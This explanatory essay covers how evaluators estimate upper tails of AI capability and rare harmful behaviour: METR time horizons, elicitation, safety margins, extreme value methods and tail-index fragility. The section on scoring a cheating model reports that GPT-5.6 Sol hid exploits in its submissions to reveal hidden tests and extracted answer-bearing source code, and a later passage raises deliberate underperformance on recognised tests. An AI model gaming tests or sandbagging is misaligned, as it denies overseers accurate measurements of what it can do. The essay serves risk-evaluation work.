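*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, after METR corrected a regularization mistake in March 2026. The upper end is 5.5 times the point estimate, while the lower end is less than half of it. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally because the task suite was nearly saturated, which made it hard to tell strong models apart. She still thought the result was high enough to show that her January forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative.

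On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. "At least" means that METR's best estimate was at or beyond the longest horizon it trusts its task suite to measure. The lower confidence limit is 8.5 hours, not 16.

Mythos Preview's interval starts higher than Opus 4.6's (8.5 hours against 5.3) but ends lower (55 hours against 66). Ranking the models by the 97.5th percentile would suggest that Opus 4.6 might be more capable, although its best estimate is lower. The likely reason is that Mythos Preview's success rate falls more steeply near the end of the suite. A steeper curve there gives a tighter upper end than a flatter one, even if the model with the steeper curve is better on every task.

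METR does not treat the upper end of an interval as its own belief about a model. When it published the interval for Opus 4.5, which reached 20 hours 25 minutes, METR said that it lacked the long tasks needed to set a confident upper bound and would be surprised if the true horizon were above 20 hours. It based that expectation on its experience using the model and on results from other tests. METR's own 97.5th percentile would therefore have been lower than the calculated one.

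### How to score a model that cheats

Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol hard to measure. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same type of agent software.

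METR normally counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 a time horizon of 11.3 hours. That is roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270.

Each rule depends on an assumption about what would have happened if the model had worked honestly. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at eight-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in two, fails honestly in two and cheats in four.

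- **Counting cheating as failure** gives a success rate of 25%. This assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly in any of those four attempts.
- **Discarding the attempts** gives 50%. This assumes the model would have done as well in them as in its honest attempts.
- **Counting cheating as success** gives 75%. This assumes the model would have solved the task every time.

If the model also succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks, METR's curve gives 50% horizons of 4, 8 and 64 hours respectively.

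Discarding attempts in which a model cheats biases the estimate if the model cheats mostly on tasks it cannot solve. It also removes a task entirely if the model cheats in every attempt, which is the main reason the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol reached 11,400 hours.

METR's usual rule gives a floor on honest performance only if METR finds nearly all the cheating, since each undetected case counts as a success. METR searches the runs by hand, with keywords and with language models, and several people then review the suspicious ones. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can change how often a model cheats. An evaluator could rewrite the instructions and run the affected tasks again, which would replace some of the assumption with data but make the new results less comparable with those of earlier models.

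METR trusted none of the three figures but still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. An argument from the trend is weakest when a model does jump ahead, which is the case an upper-tail estimate is meant to cover.

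### Longer tasks and real work

METR released new measurements on November 20, 2026. The full title of the post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the updated suite includes tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original. Citing the news outlet The Information, Faisal also reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

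The new tasks raise the suite's ceiling, but timing people remains difficult, and it is harder for week-long tasks than for those in the old suite. Faisal also reports that models still fell short of people on open-ended work that requires judgement.

A floor measured on test tasks may not hold for other kinds of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. On the companies' real internal tasks, models succeeded 80% of the time when the work would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. Time horizons extrapolated from an index of benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

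Part of the gap comes from whose working times set the scale, since an expert who knows a project may work up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors. That would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. The size of the gap is also uncertain because the essay compares the company data with horizons that were extrapolated rather than measured by METR. The company data come from ordinary use, in which a researcher may try a request once and move on, so they show what models achieve in practice and not the most those models could do.

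### Getting a model's best performance

Even a suite with enough long tasks gives only a floor on a model's capability if better prompts, tools, budgets or training would raise the score. Evaluators try to reduce this underestimate through capability elicitation before they run the main test.

METR first tries a new model on a small development set of tasks. It chooses a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the model six independent times on each task in a separate, larger test set. Keeping the two sets apart prevents METR from tuning the setup to the test tasks. Afterwards METR checks whether the runs had enough tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, because a run that reaches its limit counts as a failure even if the model was making progress. The process usually takes at least one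 or two weeks.

The choice of scaffold seems to matter less than some critics expected. METR compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, and found no significant difference. The comparison covers only the models and scaffolds METR tried, and the intervals are wide enough to include a moderate gain.

The developer's help can matter too. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex and access to a version of the model labelled "railfree". METR could also read the model's raw reasoning, in which the model reasoned extensively about the test environment. A model that recognised a test could deliberately perform below its ability. Evaluators would not discover this by giving the model a larger budget, but they might by reading its reasoning, if the model writes its intentions down.

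Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined how time horizons have grown under different caps on inference cost, the price of running a model. The doubling time stayed at around three months even under the strictest cap, so higher spending per task does not seem to explain the growth. The analysis does not show how far a particular model's horizon would rise with ten times the spending. Redwood Research also warns that models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks at each length, in which case the observed costs would understate the cost of typical work.

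### From a measured gain to a safety margin

An evaluator who has tested a model at several budgets can use the growth to estimate how much a better-funded user might achieve. One simple method assumes that the horizon is proportional to the budget raised to a fixed power γ. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours with a budget of one million tokens per run and 5 hours with two million. Doubling the budget multiplied the horizon by 1.25, so γ = log₂ 1.25, or 0.32. For a user with 200 million tokens per run, a hundred times the larger tested budget, the horizon would be

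5 × 100^0.32 = 22 hours

The safety margin is 22 hours divided by the measured 5, or 4.4. If the gain from each further doubling were instead half the previous one (12.5%, then 6.25%, and so on), the horizon at 200 million tokens would be only about 6.3 hours. Both assumptions fit the two measurements, so the evaluator needs tests at more and larger budgets to choose between them.

Measurement error has an even larger effect. If the horizon at two million tokens were 4.4 hours instead of 5, the power law would predict 8 hours at 200 million tokens. If it were 5.6 hours, the prediction would be 52 hours. Errors of 12% in either direction therefore produce projections that differ by a factor of more than six. Testing both budgets on the same tasks reduces the error in their ratio, and adding a third budget far from the other two reduces it further.

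Gains are hard to measure when a model is near the upper limit of a task suite. In the table above, a rise from 70% to 80% success on eight-hour tasks multiplies the horizon by nine, so an evaluator might greatly overstate the benefit of a larger budget. If the model already passes nearly all the tasks, the evaluator may see no benefit. Comparing success rates at a fixed task length avoids the overstatement but can still miss a benefit.

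The margin must also cover several kinds of improvement at once. Suppose better tools multiply a model's horizon by 1.5, a larger budget by 2 and extra training by 1.5. Together they multiply it by 4.5 if their effects are independent, but the factor could be as low as 2 if they all fix the same failures. An evaluator can measure the combined gain by testing the improvements together. An evaluator can also use a larger budget for more attempts at the same task, and the gain from those attempts depends on how success rates vary between tasks.

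In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave an upper projection of 13 hours 25 minutes and considered even a 20-hour horizon too low for catastrophic risk. Elicitation gains beyond those built into the trend would need to multiply the projection by only about 1.5 to reach 20 hours. By the first calculation above, a user with a hundred times the tested budget would pass that level. By the second, in which gains shrink at each doubling, the horizon would stay below 20 hours. A developer could justify either calculation under the European Commission's requirement for a safety margin.

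### Three ways to report a floor

When results reach the edge of its task suite, METR has reported a lower bound, given a wide interval, or published no estimate. Each approach has a drawback for someone who needs an upper-tail estimate.

A lower bound such as "at least 16 hours" means that the true value may be much higher. The bound is incomplete without a confidence level, as the 8.5-hour lower end for Mythos Preview shows. It also gives no percentile to compare with a danger threshold, so a risk assessor who needs a 95th percentile has to estimate it from other evidence.

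The upper end of a wide interval is a percentile, but it may depend on the formula for the curve and a few resamples. The upper end of 11,400 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol should not enter a risk calculation as if METR believed there was a 2.5% chance of a longer horizon. Readers may also quote the point estimate without the interval.

Publishing nothing avoids false precision, but it can leave out the models that matter most. METR publishes a horizon only when it has an estimate it considers reliable. In early September 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without one. METR also leaves out models because its staff time is limited, so a missing figure doesn't mean that a model was too strong to measure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, however, METR published all three estimates and explained why it trusted none of them, which gives a risk assessor more information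 than publishing nothing would.

An evaluator can also set a floor without fitting a curve. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of 31 independent tasks rated at eight hours or more and succeeds at 21. If its average success rate on such tasks were 50% or lower, the chance of 21 or more successes would be at most 3.5%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the 50% horizon is above eight hours, provided that the ratings are correct and success rates fall as tasks get longer. The same reasoning gives a ceiling of 30 hours, the length of the longest task, only if the model fails at least 21 of the 31, so a model that passes most of the tasks gets no ceiling.

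Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing each model's horizon with a chart of its estimated success rate at every task length, especially as test suites grow to include longer tasks. The chart shows how often a model fails the longest tasks and how far its reported horizon extends beyond them.

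## Extrapolating rare outcomes from the largest observed values

An evaluator who has scored 1,000 queries may need to estimate the worst score in 100,000. Since a curve fitted to all 1,000 scores can be badly wrong that far out, extreme value theory extrapolates from the largest observed values alone. This requires a weaker assumption than choosing a distribution family for all the scores, but the estimate still depends heavily on one parameter that small samples barely determine.

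### Maxima, exceedances and the tail index

Averages of many independent values tend towards a normal distribution, almost regardless of the distribution the values came from. A similar theorem covers maxima. If the distribution of the largest of n values, suitably rescaled, approaches a fixed shape as n grows, that shape is one of three types. In the Gumbel type, the chance of exceeding a high value falls exponentially. In the Fréchet type, it falls more slowly, as a power of the value. The third type has a hard upper limit.

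A maximum uses only one value from each sample, so analysts often work with exceedances instead, which are the amounts by which values pass a high threshold. For a high enough threshold, the exceedances of most common distributions approximately follow a generalized Pareto curve. The chance that an exceedance is larger than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale, and the tail index ξ sets how quickly the tail decays. The tail follows a power law if ξ is positive and has a hard upper limit if ξ is negative. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes the exponential exp(−y/σ).

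If a share s of the population passes the threshold u, the value that only a smaller share p exceeds is

u + (σ/ξ) × ((s/p)^ξ − 1)

or u + σ ln(s/p) when ξ = 0. The table applies this to a threshold at the 95th percentile and gives each result as a distance above the threshold, in units of σ.

| Tail index ξ | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | 99.999th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
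| 0 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 8.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 22.5 |

With k exceedances, the standard error of the estimated index is about (1 + ξ)/√k. An evaluator with 2,000 values has 100 above the 95th percentile, so the standard error is about 0.1 if the true index is zero. Estimates from −0.2 to 0.2 would be unsurprising in that case, and the three rows of the table could come from three samples of the same population.

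The theory also describes tails only in the limit, and lognormal tails approach their limiting form very slowly. Lognormal and Weibull curves both have an index of zero, but the two fitted earlier to one forecaster's median and 90th percentile have 99.9th percentiles of 969 and 436 hours, respectively. The log-logistic curve through the same points has an index of 0.73, the reciprocal of its shape parameter.

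### A straight line through ten scores

Jones and colleagues extrapolated elicitation probabilities, meaning each query's chance of producing the behaviour, instead of single sampled answers. A single answer almost never shows a rare behaviour, but the elicitation probability still distinguishes a query with a one-in-1,000 chance from one with a one-in-a-billion chance.

Probabilities cannot exceed 1, and those in the study ranged over dozens of orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues therefore converted each probability p to a score:

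ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ has a score of −4.5, a probability of 1% has −1.5, and a probability of 50% has 0.37. The score has no upper limit as the probability approaches 100%, so an analyst can extend a line through the scores as far as necessary without forecasting a probability above 100%.

1. Score the sampled queries and keep the ten highest scores.
2. Estimate how rare each one is. The highest of 1,000 scores counts as roughly a one-in-1,000 event and the tenth highest as roughly one in 100.
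3. Fit a straight line by least squares, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
4. Solve the line for the score that one query in n exceeds, which is −(ln n + b)/a, and convert that score back to a probability.

Suppose the line puts the one-in-1,000 score at −1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 1.1%, and the score rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in rarity. The one-in-100,000 score is then −0.5, a probability of 19%. If the score rose by 0.4 per tenfold increase instead, the probability would be 13%, and if it rose by 0.6, it would be 26%. The ten highest scores span only one factor of ten in rarity, whatever the sample size, and here the analyst extends the line over two more.

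A straight line on this plot corresponds to an exponential tail, so the method fixes the tail index of the scores at zero instead of estimating it. Jones and colleagues justify this partly by analogy. In language model training, the logarithm of the model's error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and searching more queries for the worst one resembles using more compute. This is only an intuition, so the case for the method depends on how well it forecasts.

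To test it on four models, they generated 100,000 queries on each of 19 harmful topics and split them into small evaluation sets and separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The lognormal baseline assumes the scores ψ are normally distributed, and the researchers calculated the expected maximum score from the sample's mean and standard deviation.

The average error in the highest elicitation probability was 1.7 orders of magnitude for the ten-score method and 2.4 for the lognormal, or factors of about 50 and 250. The ten-score forecast came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The lognormal forecast was too low more than twice as often, and by larger amounts. Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the ten-score error by 0.68 orders of magnitude and the lognormal error by only 0.08. A 50-fold error matters much more when the true probability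 is 1% than when it is 10⁻²⁰, and many of the true maxima were extremely small. As a result, both methods had an average absolute error within 0.02.

The researchers repeated the comparison on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or resisting a shutdown, using about 100,000 different sets of instructions to the model. On single questions, the average absolute error was 0.05 for the ten-score method and 0.12 for the lognormal, whose forecasts were too low about nine times in ten. When they averaged a model's answers over ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. The lognormal may have caught up because averaging tends to bring a distribution closer to the normal curve.

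### Why the gap is larger for frequencies

Jones and colleagues also forecast behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a fixed level between 10% and 90%. They made forecasts only where that share was so small that the sample was unlikely to contain such a query. The average error was 0.80 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 6) for the ten-score method and 3.66 (a factor of about 4,500) for the lognormal.

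Forecasting the worst query means using the fitted curve to estimate the score at a given rarity. Forecasting frequency uses the same curve to estimate how rare a given score is, and the normal curve falls so steeply in its tail that a modest error in the score becomes a huge error in the rarity.

Suppose that one query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 1% or more, and that a probability of 1% corresponds to a score five standard deviations above the mean, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under a normal distribution, one query in 10,000 scores at least 3.72 standard deviations above the mean. The forecast elicitation probability for the worst of 10,000 queries is therefore about 0.016%, which is too low by a factor of 60. Under the same distribution, only one query in 3.5 million scores at least five standard deviations above the mean, which underestimates the frequency of such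 queries by a factor of 350.

On a straight-line tail, by contrast, each further unit of score reduces the frequency by the same factor, so an error of a given size in the score changes the estimated frequency by the same factor at any distance. Part of the difference between the two experiments may be because the frequency experiment used a measure of the behaviour that gives higher probabilities.

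The researchers also averaged the forecasts, on a logarithmic scale, over all the random samples drawn for the same setting. This halved the error of the ten-score method, to 0.38, but hardly changed the lognormal error, which fell to 3.45. Averaging mostly removes the noise that comes from relying on ten points, whereas the lognormal error is mostly bias, which a larger sample doesn't remove. The lognormal error grew from 3.31 with 100 queries to 4.04 with 1,000, probably in part because forecasts from larger samples covered only rarer behaviour.

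A third quantity, aggregate risk, is the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once. It can be high even when no single query is likely to produce the behaviour, because small probabilities add up over many queries. With samples of 1,000, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude for the ten-score method and 2.5 for the lognormal.

### Where the straight line fails

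Jones and colleagues list several limits of their method. A forecast from ten scores is sensitive to which queries are sampled, and the sample may be too small to reach the part of the tail where the line holds. They tested deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the sample, while real ones can involve billions of queries. They assumed that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, which excludes people who adapt their queries to the model. Their forecasts had no uncertainty estimates and tended to be slightly too high, with the error growing the further they extrapolated.

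Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, traced this overestimate to the second step. The usual rule estimates each score's rarity from its rank, which on average understates the rarity of the highest score. For an exponential tail and 1,000 queries, the highest score has an average log-rarity of 7.49, but the rule plots it at 6.91. The tenth highest is off by only 0.05. This squeezes the top points together and makes the fitted line at least a fifth too steep on average, so the forecast overshoots by more the further it extends. Other plotting rules remove the average bias, but none removes the random error.

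The remaining error depends on the model and the queries. If the tail bends away from a straight line, the forecast is too low for tails heavier than exponential and too high for lighter ones. If deployment contains a rare kind of query that the sample lacks, the forecast is too low, possibly by a lot. For example, if one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to misbehave, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts from users will contain about a hundred. If scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones, no method can use the common prompts to forecast the effect of the rare ones.

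Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts that had been marked as toxic. They defined the risk as the probability that the model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 60. They used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050 and fitted the line to the top 50 scores instead of ten.

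These results show underestimation, whereas Jones and colleagues found slight overestimation. A likely reason is that they generated all the queries on a topic from a single instruction, which gives a fairly uniform population, whereas real prompts are a mixture of many kinds. An evaluator who wants a cautious figure cannot rely on the method to overestimate when the queries come from real users.

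Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until its tail is straight enough to forecast. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that changed the model very little reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. They warn that a model trained to lower a risk score may do so without becoming safer, so evaluators should also check it with measures not used in training.

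### Estimating one small probability directly

The ten-score method needs an elicitation probability for every sampled query. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities that the model assigns to one fixed answer, which takes a single pass through the model but misses other wordings. In a smaller test, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted how many showed the behaviour. In that test, forecasts of the highest probability among up to 10,000 queries were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 0.47 when the highest probability in the sample was used as the forecast. They could not fit the lognormal baseline because too many queries never produced the behaviour.

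Estimating a probability by counting takes more samples as the probability shrinks. If a behaviour appears in one answer in 10,000, then 500 sampled answers will contain no example 95% of the time, and an evaluator needs about 100,000 samples to expect ten examples. Several groups have looked for methods that need fewer samples. These methods apply to a single query or a defined population of queries, not to the many attempts at one task for which analysts use the beta-binomial formula.

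*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling. The researchers sampled answers from an altered copy of the model that shows the behaviour much more often, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. An answer that the copy gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as one thousandth of an event. The average of the weighted events is an unbiased estimate of how often the original model shows the behaviour.

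On five open models and 313 queries, these estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The reference values are also imprecise, since they came from 10,000 direct samples per query. Ten events in 10,000 samples give a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000. The researchers left out queries for which the direct samples contained no event, so the comparison provides little evidence about the rarest cases. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, far too low for direct sampling to confirm.

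This form of importance sampling requires access to the model's weights and a judge that reliably recognises the behaviour. The altered copy of the model must also be able to give every answer that the original can. If the original shows the behaviour in ways that the copy rarely does, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the data will reveal the error.

Estimates for single queries also depend heavily on wording. When the researchers had another model reword each query 25 times without changing its meaning, the estimated probability often shifted by several orders of magnitude. An evaluator therefore needs a distribution over wordings. The researchers took 30% of the 7,725 reworded queries as an evaluation set and used the estimates for those queries to predict the chance that the worst of the remaining queries exceeds a given risk level. The predictions were close, but a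 random split can put rewordings of the same query on both sides, which makes the test easier than forecasting for unfamiliar queries.

Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate between two models instead of between queries. They mix the word-by-word predictions of the original model with those of a less safe variant, using a weight α that runs from 0 for the variant to 1 for the original, and measure how often the behaviour occurs at mixtures where it is common. In their tests, once this rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as α rose, so they extended the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

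The estimate can be very sensitive to chance, as a simplified case with two mixtures shows. Suppose the behaviour occurs in 30 of 100 answers at α = 0.5 and in 3 of 100 at α = 0.7. The line then gives a rate of about 1 in 1,050 for the original model. With 5 occurrences at α = 0.7 instead of 3, the estimate would be 1 in 290, and with 1 it would be 1 in 16,000. Pernice and Aranguri reduce this noise by fitting the line to mixtures spaced 0.05 apart.

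They tested the method on one small model, Qwen 3 4B, using prompts that had not produced the behaviour in 100 answers. The task was to separate prompts that produced it at least once in 100,000 answers from those that never did. Their method matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it beat importance sampling. The score measures only how well a method ranks prompts, so a method could score well even if all its probabilities were wrong by the same factor. Their version of importance sampling also used one fixed variant of the model, whereas the earlier work had searched for the best one. They note that their method requires a variant in which the behaviour is common, and that the straight line they observed may not hold elsewhere.

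Neither approach works when an evaluator can only send prompts and read responses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) develops a method for that case and applies it to two wasteful behaviours, extremely long answers and endless repetition. The method uses sequential Monte Carlo, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones.

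The evaluator draws 1,000 prompts from a fixed reference distribution and finds the answer length that the top 10% reach. The evaluator then makes small random changes to the prompts behind those answers, keeping only changes whose answers still reach that length. The top 10% of this new set defines a higher length, and the process repeats until a sizable share of the set reaches the target. Each completed stage multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the lengths rose from 878 to 1,719 to 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the last set reached the target of 20,000. The estimate is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000, from 3,700 evaluations. The same number of direct samples would have contained about one such answer.

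The estimate depends strongly on the reference distribution, which Eshra and colleagues build from the vocabulary of a second, smaller model. Changing that model moved some estimates by up to a factor of 100. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated rate of endless repetition was 5% under one reference distribution and 0.09% under another. The researchers present the figures as a way to compare models on a common basis, not as rates to expect in real use. They confirmed the estimates only in four cases where direct sampling was also feasible, and make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

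An evaluator could use estimates from any of these methods in the ten-score extrapolation, but would have to allow for a further bias. The ten highest estimates in a sample tend to be too high, so noise in the individual probabilities raises the forecast even if each estimate is unbiased.

### How false tail shapes arise

A straight-line forecast assumes that the tail index is zero. With more data, an analyst can estimate the index and might use it to claim that one model has a heavier tail than another. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested how reliable such claims are, using four open models' responses to 30,000 prompts each. A classifier scored the responses for toxicity from 0 to 1.

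Zhou asked whether the index could distinguish two models that look the same by ordinary measures. Before the main runs, Zhou set five requirements that a comparison had to meet.

- **Equal means:** the 95% interval for the difference in average score must lie inside a tolerance set in advance.
- **Equal tail size:** the average of the highest 10% of scores must pass the same kind of test.
- **Sample size:** each model must have at least 500 exceedances, with more if the smallest difference worth reporting demands it.
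- **Goodness of fit:** a standard test must not reject the generalized Pareto curve for either model.
- **Stability:** the estimated index must change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentile points in either direction.

Even if a pair passed all five, Zhou would report a difference only if the two confidence intervals did not overlap and the estimates differed by more than 0.10.

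A pilot with 2,000 prompts showed why the sample-size gate matters. Zhou compared a model with a version of itself that had random noise added to its inputs. In the pilot, the tail index was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, but with 30,000 prompts the figures were 0.907 and 0.916. The pilot had only 100 values above the 95th percentile for each version, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.25, and a gap of 0.28 could easily arise by chance. Every pilot sample had passed the goodness-of-fit test.

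Those indices of around 0.9 were also misleading, because a positive index describes a tail with no upper limit and the toxicity score cannot exceed 1. In the full data, the generalized Pareto curve failed the goodness-of-fit test for three of the four models. For one of them, Mistral-Nemo, the estimated index fell from 1.21 with the threshold at the 95th percentile to −1.01 with it at the 99th, where many of the scores lay just below 1.

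Zhou removed the cap by converting each score s to its logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper or lower limit. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, the curve then fitted all four models. The indices lay between −0.18 and 0, which indicates light tails. Jones and colleagues transform scores for a similar purpose.

A tail index therefore has meaning only on a stated scale. For small scores, the logit is almost the same as the logarithm, and the logarithm of a quantity with a power-law tail has an exponential tail. The same data can therefore look heavy-tailed in raw scores and light-tailed in logits, provided the scores are below the cap. Likewise, the log-logistic curve for time horizons has an index of 0.73 in hours and zero in the logarithm of hours. An analyst can extrapolate on either scale, but a curve fitted to raw toxicity scores would assign probability to impossible scores.

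The stability gate prevented a different error. Zhou compared all six pairs of models on the logit scale at five thresholds. At the 97th percentile, one pair differed by 0.139, its intervals did not overlap, and it passed every other test. An analyst who looked only at that threshold could have published the result in good faith. It failed the stability gate because the estimate for one of the two models moved by more than 0.05 at neighbouring thresholds.

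No pair passed all the tests at any threshold. Only one pair was close enough in both mean and tail size to count as a fair comparison in the final analysis, and its indices differed by 0.095 with overlapping intervals. Zhou used the 99th percentile here, leaving about 300 exceedances per model out of 30,000, fewer than the 500 the sample-size gate requires. With 300, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 0.23 or larger, so the result does not rule out a moderate difference.

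The number of exceedances an analyst needs for each model is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)² / (difference)²

The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a difference of 0.10 and an index near zero, the formula gives about 1,570 exceedances, or 31,400 prompts with the threshold at the 95th percentile. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many exceedances. If the index were around 0.9, as in the raw scores, detecting a difference of 0.10 would take about 5,700 exceedances.

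Even 1,570 exceedances is a minimum, because Zhou's rules are stricter than the test behind the formula. In simulations with known tails and about that many exceedances, pairs with a true difference of 0.10 met the rules only about 46% of the time, because roughly half the estimated differences fell below the 0.10 that Zhou required. Pairs with a true difference of 0.15 met the rules about 90% of the time, and pairs with no difference met them at most 4% of the time.

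A second score for the responses, based on how improbable the text was under another model, failed the goodness-of-fit gate for every model. The highest scores came from a mixture of computer code, boilerplate and stray formatting, which no single curve fit. Zhou has therefore shown that the gates reject false claims, but not yet that they would accept a true one on real data. The study covers one set of prompts and four models, and Zhou chose the logit scale and the final threshold after seeing the first results.

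### Which checks carry over to capability tests

Capability suites are far smaller. METR's has 228 tasks, so about 11 lie above the 95th percentile of any quantity measured once per task. With 11 exceedances and a true index of zero, the estimated index has a standard error of 0.3, and its 95% range runs from about −0.6 to 0.6. Across that range, the 99.9th percentile would lie anywhere from 1.5 to 16 scale units above the threshold. Getting the required 1,570 exceedances would take a suite about 138 times as large, or larger still if tasks in the same family behave alike. Capability data can therefore support almost no claims about tail shape.

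The equal-means and equal-tail gates also require more than most capability tests provide. METR's intervals for single models are too wide to show that two models are practically equal, although resampling the same tasks for both would help. These two gates apply only to comparisons, so an evaluator estimating an upper percentile for one model can ignore them.

The stability and goodness-of-fit checks require nothing extra, but they are useful mainly when an estimate fails them. With a dozen exceedances, the estimated index will usually move by more than 0.05 by chance when the threshold changes, so a strict stability check will reject most estimates. That is reasonable with so little data. By contrast, the goodness-of-fit test will seldom reject any curve on a dozen points, so passing it is almost no evidence that the curve is right.

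Checking the scale matters as much for capability data as for toxicity scores. If a model succeeds in all eight attempts at many tasks, its success rates pile up at 100%, just as the raw toxicity scores piled up at their cap and misled the fits. A logit transform cannot fix this, because the logits of 0% and 100% are infinite. An evaluator would need a continuous measure for each task, or far more attempts on the tasks at either extreme.

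Some capability tests supply enough data, particularly those that ask many short questions and record the model's probability for the correct answer. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries per topic, and a test with that many questions would have about 5,000 results above the 95th percentile. For smaller suites, an evaluator can fix the index at zero on a logarithmic scale and report the result alongside those for −0.2 and 0.2. In the table at the start of this discussion, the estimates for −0.2 and 0.2 are 2.7 and 5.9 units at the 99.9th percentile, and 4.1 and 22.5 at the 99.999th. This range shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed index, but it has no confidence level, and only a calibration check against later outcomes could supply one.

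## Projecting the upper range for future models

A developer that tests its models twice a year also needs to know how capable a model could become before the next test. Forecasters estimate this by extending the trend in published time horizons. The 95th percentile of such a forecast depends on the current level, the growth rate, the shape of the growth curve, and how far a single model can deviate from the trend.

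### Adding up the uncertainty

Time horizons grow by multiplication, so it is easiest to count in doublings. If H₀ is the present horizon and g is the number of doublings per year, the horizon after t years is

log₂ H = log₂ H₀ + g × t + s

where s is how many doublings a particular model lies above or below the trend. The formula assumes exponential growth.

When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it published three doubling times: about 197 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. One year of growth at these rates would take a 50% horizon of 12 hours, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6, to 43, 83 or 206 hours. Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 therefore raises the projection almost fivefold.

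Suppose a forecaster's central estimate is a doubling time of 131 days, or 2.79 doublings per year, with a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings per year. A doubling time of 89 days is then at the 95th percentile of growth rates, and one of 197 days is at about the 12th. METR says its error bars for the present level have historically been about a factor of 2 each way. If that range is a 95% interval, the standard deviation is 0.51 doublings.

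The scatter of individual models is harder to estimate. Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex both came out in February 2026, with horizons of about 12 and 5.8 hours, roughly one doubling apart. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from November 2025, were only 0.4 doublings apart. A standard deviation of 0.5 doublings is a reasonable guess, though part of these gaps is measurement error, which the forecaster has already counted.

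If the three errors are independent and normal on the log scale, their variances add:

σ² = 0.51² + (0.8 × t)² + 0.5²

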